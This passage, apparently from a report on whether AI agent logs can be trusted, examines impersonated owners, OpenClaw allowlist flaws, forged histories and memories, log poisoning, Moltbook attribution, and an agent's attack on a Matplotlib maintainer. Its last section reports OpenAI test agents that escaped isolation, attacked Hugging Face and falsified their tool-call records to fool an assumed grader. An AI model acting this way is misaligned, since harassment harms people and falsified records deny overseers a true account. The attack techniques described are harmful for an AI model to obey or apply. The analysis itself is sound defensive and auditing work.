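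Other impersonations in the study had mixed results. Shapira's (2026) overview of *Agents of Chaos* describes an email to two agents, Doug and Mira, from someone who posed as their owner and claimed that his credentials had been stolen. Both agents rejected it, although their method of checking was circular. In a different test, a researcher posing as the owner got Ash to send a false emergency message to its whole contact list and to try to post it on a network for AI agents. These results don't establish a general success rate, but they show that an owner's name on a message doesn't prove the owner sent it.

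### What a later reader would see

The effect on an audit is easiest to see in a simplified log of the test. The ID numbers and the name Sam are invented. Here, the real Chris has user ID 1001.

| Channel | Display name | User ID | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | Sam | 2207 | Asks for information about other users |
| Existing | Chris | 2207 | Repeats the request |
| New and private | Chris | 2207 | Tells Ash to replace its files |

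If the harness had saved only the display names, the last row would show the owner telling his agent to replace its files and the agent complying. An auditor who saw only the private channel would have no reason to doubt this. An auditor who saw both channels might wonder why Ash had refused "Chris" earlier, but could easily mistake the refusal for a malfunction.

The ID column shows that one account sent all three messages. To establish that the account wasn't the owner's, the auditor also needs to know that Chris's ID is 1001. The auditor should get that number from somewhere the impostor couldn't change, such as Discord's records. An ID in Ash's instruction files wouldn't be reliable after the attack.

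Even a correct ID identifies only an account, so it wouldn't expose someone who had stolen Chris's password. Discord's own copy of the messages would be a useful outside record to check the ID column against, because it would show which account posted them.

Shapira and colleagues report that the files Ash lost included records of its interactions with people. The session logs survived, and the team published them. If an agent with unrestricted shell access can reach its session logs, an impostor could tell it to delete them too.

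### The same mistake in OpenClaw's code

An operator can leave this check to an ordinary program instead of the model. OpenClaw has an allowlist of approved senders, which a program checks before it passes on a message. This should be safer, since a persuasive tone has no effect on a program that compares two values. But in several of OpenClaw's connections to chat platforms, the program accepted a sender whose name matched one on the list.

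*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) examines 470 security advisories filed between January 31 and April 15, 2026. Each advisory describes a flaw and usually its fix. Thirteen of them concerned allowlists that trusted names or other details users could change.

One was for Nextcloud Talk, a chat service that gives each user a permanent ID and a display name. If the operator approved the ID "alice", OpenClaw also accepted anyone who chose "alice" as a display name. The fix removed display names from the comparison.

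Telegram had a less obvious version of the problem. Each account has a permanent number and can also have a username, which its holder can give up and someone else can then claim. An operator who approved "@alice" could therefore end up admitting a stranger, even if nobody was pretending to be Alice at the time. OpenClaw's developers had written an automated test to confirm that usernames worked. When they fixed the flaw, they kept the test but reversed the expected result, so it now confirms that OpenClaw blocks these messages.

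The developers also supplied a repair tool that replaces each username in an old allowlist with its account number, which avoids locking out legitimate users. However, the tool looks up whoever holds the username now, so if someone else has already taken it, the tool will permanently approve the new holder. Operators would need to check the account numbers with the people they meant to approve.

The Telegram fix didn't extend to OpenClaw's other platforms. IANS's *OpenClaw Zero-Days Allow Attackers to Hijack Agents Across Messaging Platforms* (2026), a news report from June, covers five flaws found by Philip Garabandic, a security engineer. He used an AI-driven tool to search other parts of OpenClaw's code for patterns from its earlier vulnerabilities. The flaws affected Slack, Discord, Matrix, Zalo and Microsoft Teams. IANS mentions no actual attack that used them.

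OpenClaw's developers fixed the flaws on the five platforms over three releases. Version 2026.5.3 covered Slack, according to GitLab's *GHSA-c29c-2q9c-pc86* (2026), and Zalo, according to OSV's *GHSA-w7m7-3xcf-mp48* (2026). Version 2026.5.7 covered Discord and Matrix, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-53849* and Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-55376* (2026). Version 2026.5.12 covered Microsoft Teams, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-62224* (2026). OSV lists the Zalo flaw's severity as 8.6 out of 10 and the Teams flaw's as 2.3. The lower score reflects the assumption that an attack depends on particular conditions and gives the attacker limited access.

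For Slack, the fix made user IDs the default. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-53823* says operators can still turn on name matching with the "dangerouslyAllowNameMatching" setting, which the documentation reserves for emergencies. To check whether a Slack message came from an approved person, an auditor therefore needs to know the software version and this setting as well as have the log.

### When the impostor's ID is on the approved list

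Secondary accounts of the flaw differ. SecureLayer7 says that OpenClaw compared the display name on an incoming Slack message with the allowlist. VPN Central's *Five OpenClaw Flaws Let Attackers Hijack Trusted AI Agent Access* says the main problem occurred at startup, when OpenClaw looked up user IDs for the names on the allowlist and then checked messages against those IDs. VPN Central is a weak source, but its account fits an earlier change to the Discord connection. After that change, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25425* (2026), OpenClaw preferred user IDs that it had looked up from names, and left the names in the operator's settings.

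Suppose the operator approves "Chris", and the account with ID 2207 takes that name before OpenClaw restarts. According to VPN Central, OpenClaw could then add 2207 to the list of approved IDs. Anyone reading the log would see a genuine user ID that matches the list on every later message from the impostor. The approval might remain until the next restart even if the impostor changed the display name back.

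An auditor who checked the message against OpenClaw's list would find nothing wrong. The error is in the list, so the auditor would have to compare the list with an earlier copy or ask Chris for his ID. A harness log of each lookup, with the name, the resulting ID and the time, would also help.

The weakness also returned on Matrix, where OpenClaw had already fixed it. In February 2026, GCVE advised operators in *GHSA-rmxw-jxxx-4cpc* (2026) to put only full user IDs in their Matrix allowlists and to upgrade to version 2026.2.2. The later flaw again involved display names. Suwansathit and colleagues attribute the repeated mistakes to developers writing each platform's connection separately, with its own identity check. They recommend a single shared check, which reviewers would have to examine only once.

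### Gateways open to the internet

Allowlists apply to messages from chat platforms, but an operator can also connect directly to OpenClaw's gateway, the program that passes messages between the chat platforms, the agent and its tools. In Shapira and colleagues' setup, each agent had a web interface that required a token, a secret string that works like a password. Someone who gets into such an interface may be able to send the agent messages as its operator, without copying anyone's display name.

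The gateway accounted for 121 of the 470 advisories that Suwansathit and colleagues studied, more than any other part of OpenClaw. In one flaw, a tool call could make OpenClaw connect to an outside server and send its token there. The server's owner could then have used the token to pose as the operator. According to GitLab's Slack advisory, OpenClaw still trusts authenticated gateway operators, so fixing the allowlists doesn't protect against a stolen token. As with the stolen password in the refund case, the thief's messages would be logged as the operator's, though the connection's network address might expose the thief.

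*ASTELD* (2026), a paper that includes a security review of OpenClaw, cites reports of about 500,000 installations facing the internet. More than 30,000 of them had material security risks, and attackers could run their own code on over 15,000 through known flaws. These figures don't show how many control panels would have accepted a stranger's message, since an installation that faces the internet may still require a token. An attacker who can run code on a machine may also be able to edit the log, including the user IDs in it.

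## Saved conversations that are altered and loaded again

An intruder who edits a log after a run misleads the people who read it. If the harness later loads the same file to continue the conversation, the edit also misleads the agent, because the model treats whatever the harness loads as its own past. This can happen even without a long break in the conversation. According to Pirch and colleagues, OpenClaw-style agents fetch the session's context and relevant long-term memories every time an event arrives.

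### An approval that nobody gave

Suppose the furniture shop requires a manager's approval for refunds above $200. One evening a customer asks for a $4,800 refund, the agent checks for an approval, and the harness saves the conversation. Someone then changes one line of the saved file before morning.

| Line | Label | Saved in the evening | Loaded in the morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | system (operator) | Refunds above $200 need a manager's approval | Unchanged |
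| 2 | user | A customer asks for $4,800 back | Unchanged |
| 3 | assistant (agent) | Tool call: look up the manager's decision | Unchanged |
| 4 | tool | No decision yet | Approved by the manager |

When the customer writes again, the harness loads the file, adds the new message and sends everything to the model. The model treats line 4 as the answer to its question, so a refund now appears to comply with line 1. The model requests the refund, the harness pays it, and the log gains two true entries, the tool call and the payment result.

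The forger can then change line 4 back. An auditor would find that the agent paid after reading that no decision had been made, and would probably blame the model. The manager could say that he never approved the refund, but this wouldn't reveal the forgery, because the restored log shows no approval either. Only a copy of the text the model received that morning would show why it paid.

### A history that ends in a tool call

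When an approval is forged, the model still decides whether to act, and it might refuse or check again. Some harnesses can act on a forged message before the model sees it. *Trusted Message History*, part of the documentation for Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, warns that an agent treats its history as trusted input, and that a history can contain tool calls and tool results as well as text. In the Python version, if the most recent message contains a tool call, the harness runs that tool on the next invocation without calling the model first, so whoever wrote the message chooses the tool and its arguments.

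If the shop's harness worked this way, someone could add a call to refund $4,800 to the end of the saved file. The harness would pay as soon as it resumed, and the log would show the call under the agent's label, followed by a genuine payment result. Training the model to rank instructions wouldn't help, because the payment would go through before the model received any input. If the provider keeps its models' responses, it could show that none of them contained the call. Otherwise, the shop would need some other record.

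Strands Agents advises developers to build the history from their own application, or to load it from storage that only the application can write to. If an application must accept a history that a caller can influence, the developer should remove tool calls from the end of it. The harness checks only the last message, so if a history ends in two messages that each contain only a tool call, removing the last one would cause the harness to run the other. The removal therefore repeats until the last message has no tool call, and it keeps any text in the messages it changes.

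According to the documentation, this only prevents forged calls from reaching a tool directly. Injected text and forged tool results elsewhere in the history still reach the model. The repair would delete a forged refund call from the end of the shop's file but leave "Approved by the manager" in line 4, and the model might then request the same refund itself. The repair also removes genuine calls that the harness hadn't yet run, so an interrupted agent may lose pending work.

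### Histories that visitors can edit

On some websites, a visitor can alter a chatbot's conversation history without breaking into anything. Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Meets the Web*, studied 17 plugins that add chatbots to websites. Most communicate over a web protocol that doesn't preserve the conversation between requests, so the plugin has to store it on a server, with the model's provider or in the visitor's browser. Eight plugins, used by about 8,000 websites, had the browser send back some or all of the history with each message and didn't check whether the visitor had changed it. A visitor could add messages under any role, including system.

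Attempts to misuse the chatbots, for example to write code, succeeded three to eight times as often when the attacker forged the conversation history. Strict system prompts could block such off-topic tasks, but they gave limited protection against attackers who tried to make a chatbot call a tool with arguments they had chosen. If the furniture shop used one of these plugins, a customer could write the manager's approval himself, and his words would appear as the shop's in a log taken from the browser's copy of the conversation.

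The figure of 8,000 websites probably overstates the number of working chatbots. Kaya and colleagues took their list from an August 2024 web archive, and of the 200 sites they checked by hand across all 17 plugins, 125 had a working chatbot. The developers of the most widely used plugin made critical fixes after the researchers contacted them.

### Session files on a developer's computer

Coding agents often save their sessions in ordinary files. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes each session to the user's home folder as it runs, with one message, tool result or other record per line. According to Anthropic's *Manage sessions*, a user can resume a session by giving its ID or a file's location. Anthropic also says that the files are unencrypted and that the operating system's file permissions are "the only protection". A program running under the user's account can therefore usually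 edit them.

When Claude Code summarises older messages to save space, the messages stay in the session file, but a resumed session loads the summary instead. Editing the old messages would therefore mislead a human reader without affecting the agent. If someone edited the summary, it would mislead the agent, and an auditor who read only the messages would miss the change. Claude Code deletes session files after 30 days by default, so an investigation that starts after that may find neither the messages nor the summary.

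*Your AI Agent Has a Memory Problem* (Figueroa and Eddings, 2026) describes tests by 0DIN, a company that pays researchers to find flaws in AI models, on session files from Claude Code and Codex. When a file recorded an authorisation that nobody had given, the model carried on as if it were real, and models sometimes invented signed documents to justify what they were doing. The team counted 138 manipulation attempts across 918 Claude Code sessions, but the report gives no separate success rate for edited histories. Models still refused to help with drug synthesis in more than 15 attempts under various pretexts, and reasoning before answering helped them notice fabricated messages that they wouldn't have written.

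The fabricated sessions left traces, such as evenly spaced timestamps, message IDs in the wrong format and the name of a model that hadn't handled the session. Such traces are good evidence of forgery, but their absence proves little because a patient forger can avoid them.

Figueroa and Eddings also write that whoever resumes a manipulated session inherits "all its fabricated permissions". Anthropic's documentation describes a narrower inheritance, because the harness keeps permission settings separate from the conversation. When a user resumes a session from the terminal, Claude Code usually restores the session's permission mode, but not the mode that bypasses permission checks. If the user copies a session into a new process, actions they had allowed for the original session need approval again. Claude Code also doesn't rerun a tool that was still running when the previous process ended.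 The model may treat a false approval in the file as real, but these rules limit what the harness will do without the user's approval.

### Forged memories of finished checks

An agent with long-term memory can be misled by a forged record without reloading a whole conversation, because it searches its memory for notes relevant to the new task and adds them to the prompt. In *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) planted notes in which the agent appeared to have already completed a safety check, then added more notes that cited the earlier forgeries as precedent. None of the notes gave the agent an order. Each was labeled as verified and as the agent's own, because the attacker could fill in those labels too.

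The researchers tested three agents: one that imports medical records, one that answers questions using search tools, and one that shops online. They tried to make the first skip validating patient data, the second skip looking up an answer, and the third skip comparing products. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent behaved carefully with an empty memory and took the attacker's chosen action with the forged memory. The table shows the success rates for agents running GPT-4o-mini, with 50 trials for each condition.

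| Agent | No defence | Keyword filter | A-MemGuard | SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical records | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Question answering | 52% | 52% | 46% | 6% |
| Shopping | 48% | 48% | 38% | 0% |

GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B gave the same results on the medical agent. Karamchandani and colleagues suggest that this agent was so vulnerable because it had to choose between two actions and its prompt contained no competing evidence. The other agents could see search passages or product listings. All the tests ran in simulated settings on models from 2024, so the rates may not apply to current agents in real hospitals or shops.

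The keyword filter failed because the forged notes contained no suspicious words. A-MemGuard failed because it looks for notes that differ from the majority, and the forged notes had become the majority. A more compute-intensive version that uses a language model as the judge also failed on the medical agent.

SENTINEL is the researchers' own defence. Its main component scores five signs of forgery from 0 to 1, such as unusually many stock phrases about established practice, and combines them:

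$$F = 0.2\,(s_1 + s_2 + s_3 + s_4 + s_5)$$

It rejects a note if $F$ is above 0.5, which requires at least three signs. The whole defence adds less than a millisecond per note and rejected none of 326 genuine notes. Without the scoring component, the attack's success rate on the medical agent returned to 100%.

These results are weaker than they look. The researchers took the list of suspicious phrases from their own attack, so the test partly measured whether the defence could detect text it had been built to detect. When they reworded the forgeries to avoid the defence's patterns, the scoring component gave no significant protection. Even with the original wording, zero successful attacks in 50 trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%.

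An auditor who read the medical agent's log would see that the agent retrieved a note reporting a completed check and then imported the data. The log would record the retrieval accurately but attribute the note to the wrong author. If the software that validates patient data keeps its own record, the auditor could look there to see whether the check took place.

### Editing a history to hide what happened

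A forger may want to influence what people believe about a run rather than what the agent does next. *Manipulate User LLM Chat History*, technique AML.T0092 in the research organisation MITRE's ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes an intruder who edits or deletes messages, or creates new conversations. The intruder does this to hide lasting changes to a model's behaviour or to hide attempts to learn private information about the user, and needs the victim's login tokens or direct access to the chat interface. By contrast, MITRE's *Thread* covers instructions that someone adds to a conversation to have a continuing effect on the model.

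The victim may not notice a message that someone adds from elsewhere, even with the chat open. According to MITRE, many chat programs load the history only once, when the user opens the chat. An intruder could ask a shop's agent to send a refund to a different card, wait for the payment and delete the exchange before the customer next opens the chat. The agent would lose the exchange too, so asking it what happened wouldn't help. The payment service would still have a record of the refund and the card.

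### Log text that outsiders write

An outsider can also put words into a log without access to the file. In February 2026, the security company Eye Security was setting up OpenClaw and asked the agent to troubleshoot the installation, so the agent read its own logs. Eye Security's *Log Poisoning in OpenClaw* (2026) reports that these logs contained text from outside programs that had tried to connect. OpenClaw's gateway recorded details that those programs supplied about themselves, even if the connection closed before login. A stranger who could reach the gateway could write almost 14,800 characters into the log this way.

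Eye Security planted instructions in the log and asked the agent to troubleshoot. The agent read them, warned its user about a possible injection and took no action. The company couldn't reliably get the agent to obey, so the test shows only that a stranger's words reached the model. GitHub's *OpenClaw log poisoning (indirect prompt injection) via WebSocket headers* (2026), the official advisory, rates the flaw as low severity. Version 2026.2.13 fixed it by shortening the recorded text and removing control characters.

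The log entry was genuine in that the gateway had accurately recorded what a stranger sent. But the planted text imitated the log's format, so part of it looked like a separate record and could mislead a human reader too. GitHub advises users to treat logs as untrusted input when debugging with an AI system, and not to let software carry out instructions found in them.

### What each remedy stops

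Whether a remedy would stop the $4,800 payment depends on how the false approval got into the history.

| Source of the false approval | File permissions | Storage on a server | Integrity check on loading | Renewed approval before payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another user of the computer edits the file | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A customer edits the history in his browser | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
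| A malicious program runs under the agent's account | No | Only if it can't write to the server | Only if it can't replace the fingerprint | Only if the check runs elsewhere |
| The agent saves a false statement from an order note | No | No | No | Yes |
| The operator edits the history | No | No | No | No |

File permissions can keep other accounts from changing an agent's saved history, but the agent itself usually has to write to it. In all four OpenClaw-style agents that Pirch and colleagues tested, the code that controlled file access ran with the same privileges as the code that processed incoming text. An attacker who takes over the text-processing code may therefore also get past the file controls.

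Moving the history to a server would have protected the eight chatbot plugins from their visitors, but not from someone who can write to the server's database. In a demonstration by the security company Snyk, a flaw in a booking application let the tester plant a false conversation in its database, and the application's chatbot then deleted a booking against its own policy. The server's owner may also be dishonest. *VCT* (2026), a proposal for verifiable chat transcripts, assumes that a server may forge, delete or change messages, and that a user may disclose only the parts of a conversation that make the server look bad.

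An integrity check compares the history with a fingerprint (a hash) from the last time the harness saved it. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom, 2026) tested a check that restores the last clean copy if the two don't match. It caught all 126 altered histories for each model tested, with no false alarms. A good hash function should produce this result, and the check doesn't use the model, so repeating the test on several models adds little. The paper cites a similar system that made agents only 2–4% slower.

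Giovanny and colleagues assume that the attacker can't change the stored fingerprints and that the software storing them can be trusted. Even then, the check shows only that the history hasn't changed since the harness saved it. If a compromised plugin adds a forged memory through the usual route, the harness will fingerprint it like any other. The researchers also split false claims into fragments that looked harmless individually, and none of their checks flagged them.

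Renewed approval keeps the final decision from depending on the history. Just before paying, the payment software prompts the manager for approval or looks up his decision in a system that the agent can't edit. This also works against a tool call that the harness runs without the model, if the payment software makes the check itself. Karamchandani and colleagues object that an agent that always repeats its checks loses much of the benefit of memory. The shop could repeat checks only for payments and other actions that are hard to undo, but an agent with a forged history could still give customers false information. The manager also needs to see the amount and the order from an independent source. If his approval screen shows only the agent's summary of the conversation, he may approve the refund because he reads there that he already has.

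## People posting as AI agents: Moltbook and the Matplotlib dispute

A person can pass as an AI agent by publishing under its name, without altering its message history or log. Readers then have only the text and the account name to judge by. In early 2026, many people attributed striking posts to AI agents on this basis, first on the social site Moltbook and then in a dispute over Matplotlib, a free software library.

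Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a Reddit-like discussion site that officially admitted only AI agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw. Within days, accounts had claimed to be conscious, founded a religion called Crustafarianism and published manifestos against humanity. Some researchers also accepted that the accounts were AI agents. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), which examined whether the accounts became more alike by interacting, called them "autonomous AI agents".

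### What a Moltbook account proved

When an owner registered an agent, Moltbook issued an API key, a secret string that a program sends with each request to identify its account. According to Okta's *Agents run amok*, anyone who obtained an agent's key could post as that agent. The owner could also type a message and send it with the key, so a post sent with the right key didn't prove that a language model had written it. Wiz, a security company, found in *Hacking Moltbook* that the site had no way to tell an AI from a person with a script.

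Even the link between a post and the agent's owner was unreliable, because a database misconfiguration exposed the keys of about 1.5 million agents to anyone on the internet. Wiz also confirmed, by changing a post, that outsiders could edit existing ones. Moltbook blocked access to the keys at 23:29 UTC on January 31, but outsiders could still edit posts until 00:44 the next morning. Wiz doesn't report that anyone else exploited the flaw. Still, a post from before the repair could have come from the agent's model, its owner or a stranger, and someone could have edited it later.

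The database listed about 17,000 owners, or one for every 88 agents. Wiz concluded that the network "was largely humans operating fleets of bots", a line that Fortune (2026) repeated. But the number of owners doesn't show who wrote the posts, because an owner could let 88 agents post by themselves or write every post for a single agent.

The most widely shared posts were even harder to credit to agents, because they spread as screenshots. According to Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute looked into several of them and traced some to accounts that people used for marketing. Others, he found, showed posts that didn't exist on the site, and a forger doesn't need a key to invent a screenshot.

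### Separating people from agents by timing

Li, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, tried to measure how many Moltbook accounts people directed. The method relies on OpenClaw's "heartbeat", a timer that wakes an agent at regular intervals. Moltbook's instructions set the interval at four hours or more. At each heartbeat, the agent reads the site, decides whether to post and goes dormant again. A person can prompt an agent at any moment, so Li expected human involvement to make posting times irregular.

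The test uses the coefficient of variation:

$$\text{CV} = \frac{s}{\bar{t}}$$

Here $\bar{t}$ is the average time between an account's posts, and $s$ is the standard deviation of those times, which measures how much they vary. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a CV of about 0.2, while gaps of 1, 1, 2 and 20 hours give a CV well above 1. Li left out comments because agents often write them in reaction to other users.

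Li collected 226,938 posts and classified the 9,838 accounts that had posted at least five times in two weeks.

| CV | Accounts | Share | Li's interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 1,510 | 15.3% | Autonomous |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | 2,941 | 29.9% | Unclear |
| Above 1.0 | 5,387 | 54.8% | Human-influenced |

These are shares of accounts, not posts, and they exclude the 82% of the collection's 55,932 accounts that had posted too rarely. "Human-influenced" covers both an owner who writes a post himself and one who only tells the agent to post now.

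Li acknowledges that a person can defeat the test by scheduling prompts at regular intervals. An owner can also tell the agent in its standing instructions to promote a cryptocurrency, and the account will look autonomous because it posts on a timer. Regular timing shows only that a machine sent the posts. On February 5, four accounts together published more than 118,000 comments. When two of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, which Li attributes to coordinated scripts.

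An agent acting alone can also fail the test. Suppose it wakes every four hours and posts with probability $p$ each time. The number of heartbeats from one post to the next has a mean of $1/p$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-p}/p$, so

$$\text{CV} = \sqrt{1-p}$$

An agent that posts at half its heartbeats has a CV of about 0.71, which Li would count as unclear. An agent would have to post at more than three quarters of its heartbeats to get a CV below 0.5.

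The outage after the security breach is a more serious problem. Moltbook was offline until February 3. Li puts the outage at 44 hours, but the start and end times in the paper are about 68 hours apart. An agent that posted every four hours for about two weeks, except during a 68-hour outage, would have 63 gaps of four hours and one of 68. Its average gap would be 5 hours, with a standard deviation of 8 hours and a CV of 1.6. With a 44-hour outage, the CV would be about 1.1. In both cases, the test would classify an otherwise perfectly regular agent as human-influenced. Li describes removing gaps of less than a second but mentions no correction for the outage. If there was none, the 54.8% may include many agents that kept to their timers.

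Li had no posts of known authorship to test the method on, so Li also used the outage as the main check. Moltbook had reset every agent's login, and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Among accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that the accounts people were directing came back first, as expected.

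This check is weak. The 36.9% conflicts with the 54.8% in the main results, and according to another passage in the paper, the heartbeat-driven agents resumed first. Every agent needed its owner to reconnect it, so an agent may have returned early only because its owner was paying attention. An account that posted both before the outage and soon after it also has a long gap in its record, and that gap alone could produce the high figure.

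Li also compared timing with two other signals, promotional language in the posts and the owners' Twitter profiles, and found almost no association with either. Li takes this to mean that the signals capture different aspects of human influence, but the result would be the same if timing had little to do with human influence.

Li then traced six much-discussed themes, including consciousness and Crustafarianism, to the first account that mentioned each. Three of these accounts posted at irregular times, one had unclear timing and Li couldn't classify the other two. But the first account to use a keyword may not have written the posts that later spread. Li also attributed the anti-human manifestos to people because they fell from 0.43% of posts before the outage to 0.06% after it. Posts about "my human" also fell almost fourfold, though, which Li explains by a disruption to Moltbook's own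 topic suggestions. A fall after the outage therefore doesn't show who wrote the earlier posts.

Li finished the paper in under three weeks with extensive help from AI tools, and warns that it may still contain errors. The paper is another reason not to credit Moltbook's famous posts to agents acting alone, but its percentages are a poor estimate of how much people wrote.

### An attack on a Matplotlib maintainer

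In February 2026, a GitHub account called "crabby-rathbun", which also used the name MJ Rathbun, proposed a small speed improvement to Matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. Willison (2026), a software developer, thought the account was running on OpenClaw. Scott Shambaugh, one of Matplotlib's volunteer maintainers, closed the proposal. The project requires a person to be involved in new code contributions, and he had set this task aside for beginners. The account replied with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words that attacked him by name and accused him of prejudice.

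In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh wrote that the agent had acted autonomously. The AI Incident Database (2026), a public catalogue of AI failures, lists the post more cautiously, as "allegedly" published by the agent. In later posts, Shambaugh set out three explanations and estimated the odds of each.

| Explanation | Shambaugh's odds | Some of the evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
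| The agent wrote and published the post without instruction or approval | 75% | Long, continuous activity, and research too fast for a person |
| The operator told the agent to write the post, or approved it | 20% | The operator could send messages throughout, and their account of events is unverifiable |
| There was no agent, and a person wrote the post or prompted a chatbot for it | 5% | No attack of this type had happened before |

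The best evidence that an agent existed was the account's activity on GitHub. Shambaugh found that the account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the attack eight hours in. A person is unlikely to have done all of this by hand. But the operator could have sent the agent private instructions at any point during that time, and they wouldn't appear on GitHub.

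He also plotted the account's activity by time of day, which might have revealed when a person was at the keyboard. He learned little from the plot because the agent often replied to other people, so it mostly reflected when users in the United States were active.

Writing style is similarly limited as evidence. The agent's posts had the usual marks of AI-written text. A later post by the operator had spelling errors, a more rambling style and a different kind of apostrophe, which suggests that the operator didn't type the agent's posts. But the attack would also read like AI-written text if the operator had asked a model to write it. One reader of Shambaugh's blog argued that the attack differed so much in style from the agent's other posts that a person must have been steering it.

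As evidence for the third explanation, Shambaugh cited an estimate that people posing as bots had produced 54% of Moltbook's activity. This appears to be Li's figure, which is the share of classified accounts with irregular timing, not the share of activity that came from people. It is also weak evidence about a single GitHub account.

### What the operator said

About six days after the attack, someone came forward anonymously as the operator. They called the agent a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. They had told it to set its own reminders for checking GitHub and to blog about its work. Most of their messages were short, such as "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reviewing it before publication, and said they responded to the negative feedback only by telling the agent to act more professionally. In Shambaugh's copy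 of the statement, one line of the denial reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", apparently with a "not" missing.

Before this, Shambaugh had asked anyone who said the agent was theirs to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This would prove that they controlled the account, but not that their story was true. The operator did show that they could post to the agent's blog, which helps to confirm who they were but also means they may have been able to post there by hand on the day of the attack.

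The operator also published the agent's "soul document", the OpenClaw file that defines an agent's personality. It describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and includes the instruction "Don't stand down", but it also includes an instruction not to be unpleasant to people and doesn't mention retaliation. The agent had posted the same text without the last few lines. The match is weak evidence that the file is genuine, since the operator could have supplied both copies.

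The operator may not have written every line of the file, because the agent could edit it. In a passage quoted on Hacker News, a discussion forum, the operator couldn't say when some lines had appeared. They had connected the agent to Moltbook early on and assumed that its configuration had gradually changed there. If so, Moltbook text whose authorship is unknown may have shaped the agent's standing instructions.

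In one comment, the agent wrote that its operator hadn't told it to stop arguing with maintainers until after the incident. According to Shambaugh, the agent also claimed in that comment that it had deployed itself and given itself this guidance. He considered the comment confused and advised against relying on it.

Much of the evidence is probably gone. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted* (2026) reports that the operator deleted the virtual machine and server the agent ran on. This would have erased any session logs or earlier versions of the soul document stored only there. Shambaugh asked GitHub to keep the account, so the public record of what the agent did may survive. The operator's identity and private messages remain unverified, as does the claim that the operator hadn't seen the attack in advance.

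Shambaugh thinks the exact explanation matters little to the people such attacks target, because harassment is now easy and hard to trace either way. It matters more to anyone assigning blame. Daniel Feenberg, a reader commenting on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026), objected that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing the prompt.

### Authorship and autonomy

The dispute involves separate questions of authorship (whether a model wrote the post) and autonomy (whether it did so without a person telling it to). Proving that a model wrote the post wouldn't show whether the agent acted alone or the operator ordered the attack, because a model would have written it in either case.

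If the provider signed a model's output, for example, the signature would show that the model had produced those exact words, but not whose idea they were. An operator can give a model a finished text to repeat word for word, and the signature would still be valid. Similarly, the furniture shop's manager could tell the agent to refund $4,800 to a friend and later blame a malfunction. A signature on the tool call would be genuine, because the model would have requested the refund, but it wouldn't reveal the manager's instruction.

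A provider's copy of the model calls would be more useful if it included inputs as well as outputs. The input to the call that produced the attack should contain the soul document and any recent order from the operator. Earlier calls could show when "Don't stand down" first appeared. If the agent added the line itself, one of the model's responses should contain the tool call that edited the file. If none does, a person or another program probably made the change.

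This would only work if the copies were complete. The operator said they had switched between models from several providers so that, as Shambaugh puts it, "no one company had the full picture". If one provider's copy contained no order to attack Shambaugh, the order could still have gone to another provider's model, which might have left a note in the agent's memory. The operator could also have drafted the post in a separate chat and given it to the agent to publish. A single surviving instruction could prove that someone told the agent to attack Shambaugh, but proving that nobody did would require every message to the agent and every change to its files since the operator set it up.

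Even with all of that, people could disagree about what counts as telling the agent to attack. Under his first explanation, Shambaugh counts a deliberately combative soul document as negligence by an operator who didn't order the attack. Someone else could read the same file, together with the message "you respond, dont ask me", as the operator authorising the agent to fight back.

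## Altered tool-call records in the Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their own records, whereas in the cases described so far, people or outside programs inserted the false text. OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software and had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI studying the logs.

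Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that some agents made the logged tool call differ from the one the computer carried out. Each agent had to obtain a "flag", a piece of data that proves a break-in, by exploiting a particular weakness in a program, and many of these tasks were impossible. The agents had worked out the flags another way, but they believed an automated grader would read their transcripts (the log of each run, including the agent's reasoning) and reject flags obtained in the wrong way, so they tried to deceive it. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI ran no such check.

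### What the altered entries looked like

At least 96 of the investigators' roughly 1,300 transcripts, about 7%, had clear signs of altered tool calls. Every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test. In one transcript, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL" and then pause, but the recorded result is "SPOOFTEST", with no pause.

A reader can spot that mismatch without any other record. The agent's reasoning made it even clearer, because the agent then noted that the test had worked. Agents didn't seem interested in disguising their reasoning, even though a grader with the full transcript could also have read it. Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts for attempts to disguise reasoning and found none. An agent's transcript also included the steps it took to prepare an alteration.

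Agents using the technique saw no output that was missing from their transcripts. An altered transcript should therefore be accurate about the text the model received, but it is wrong about what the computer did. These entries would have passed a hash-chain check, which detects only changes made after an entry is written, because they were already false when the system first wrote them.

One agent tested an alteration by checking for the command's effect. It ran a command that should have created a file. The log contained a result, but the file didn't exist. An investigator can repeat this kind of check only while the machine still exists or if another system recorded the effect.

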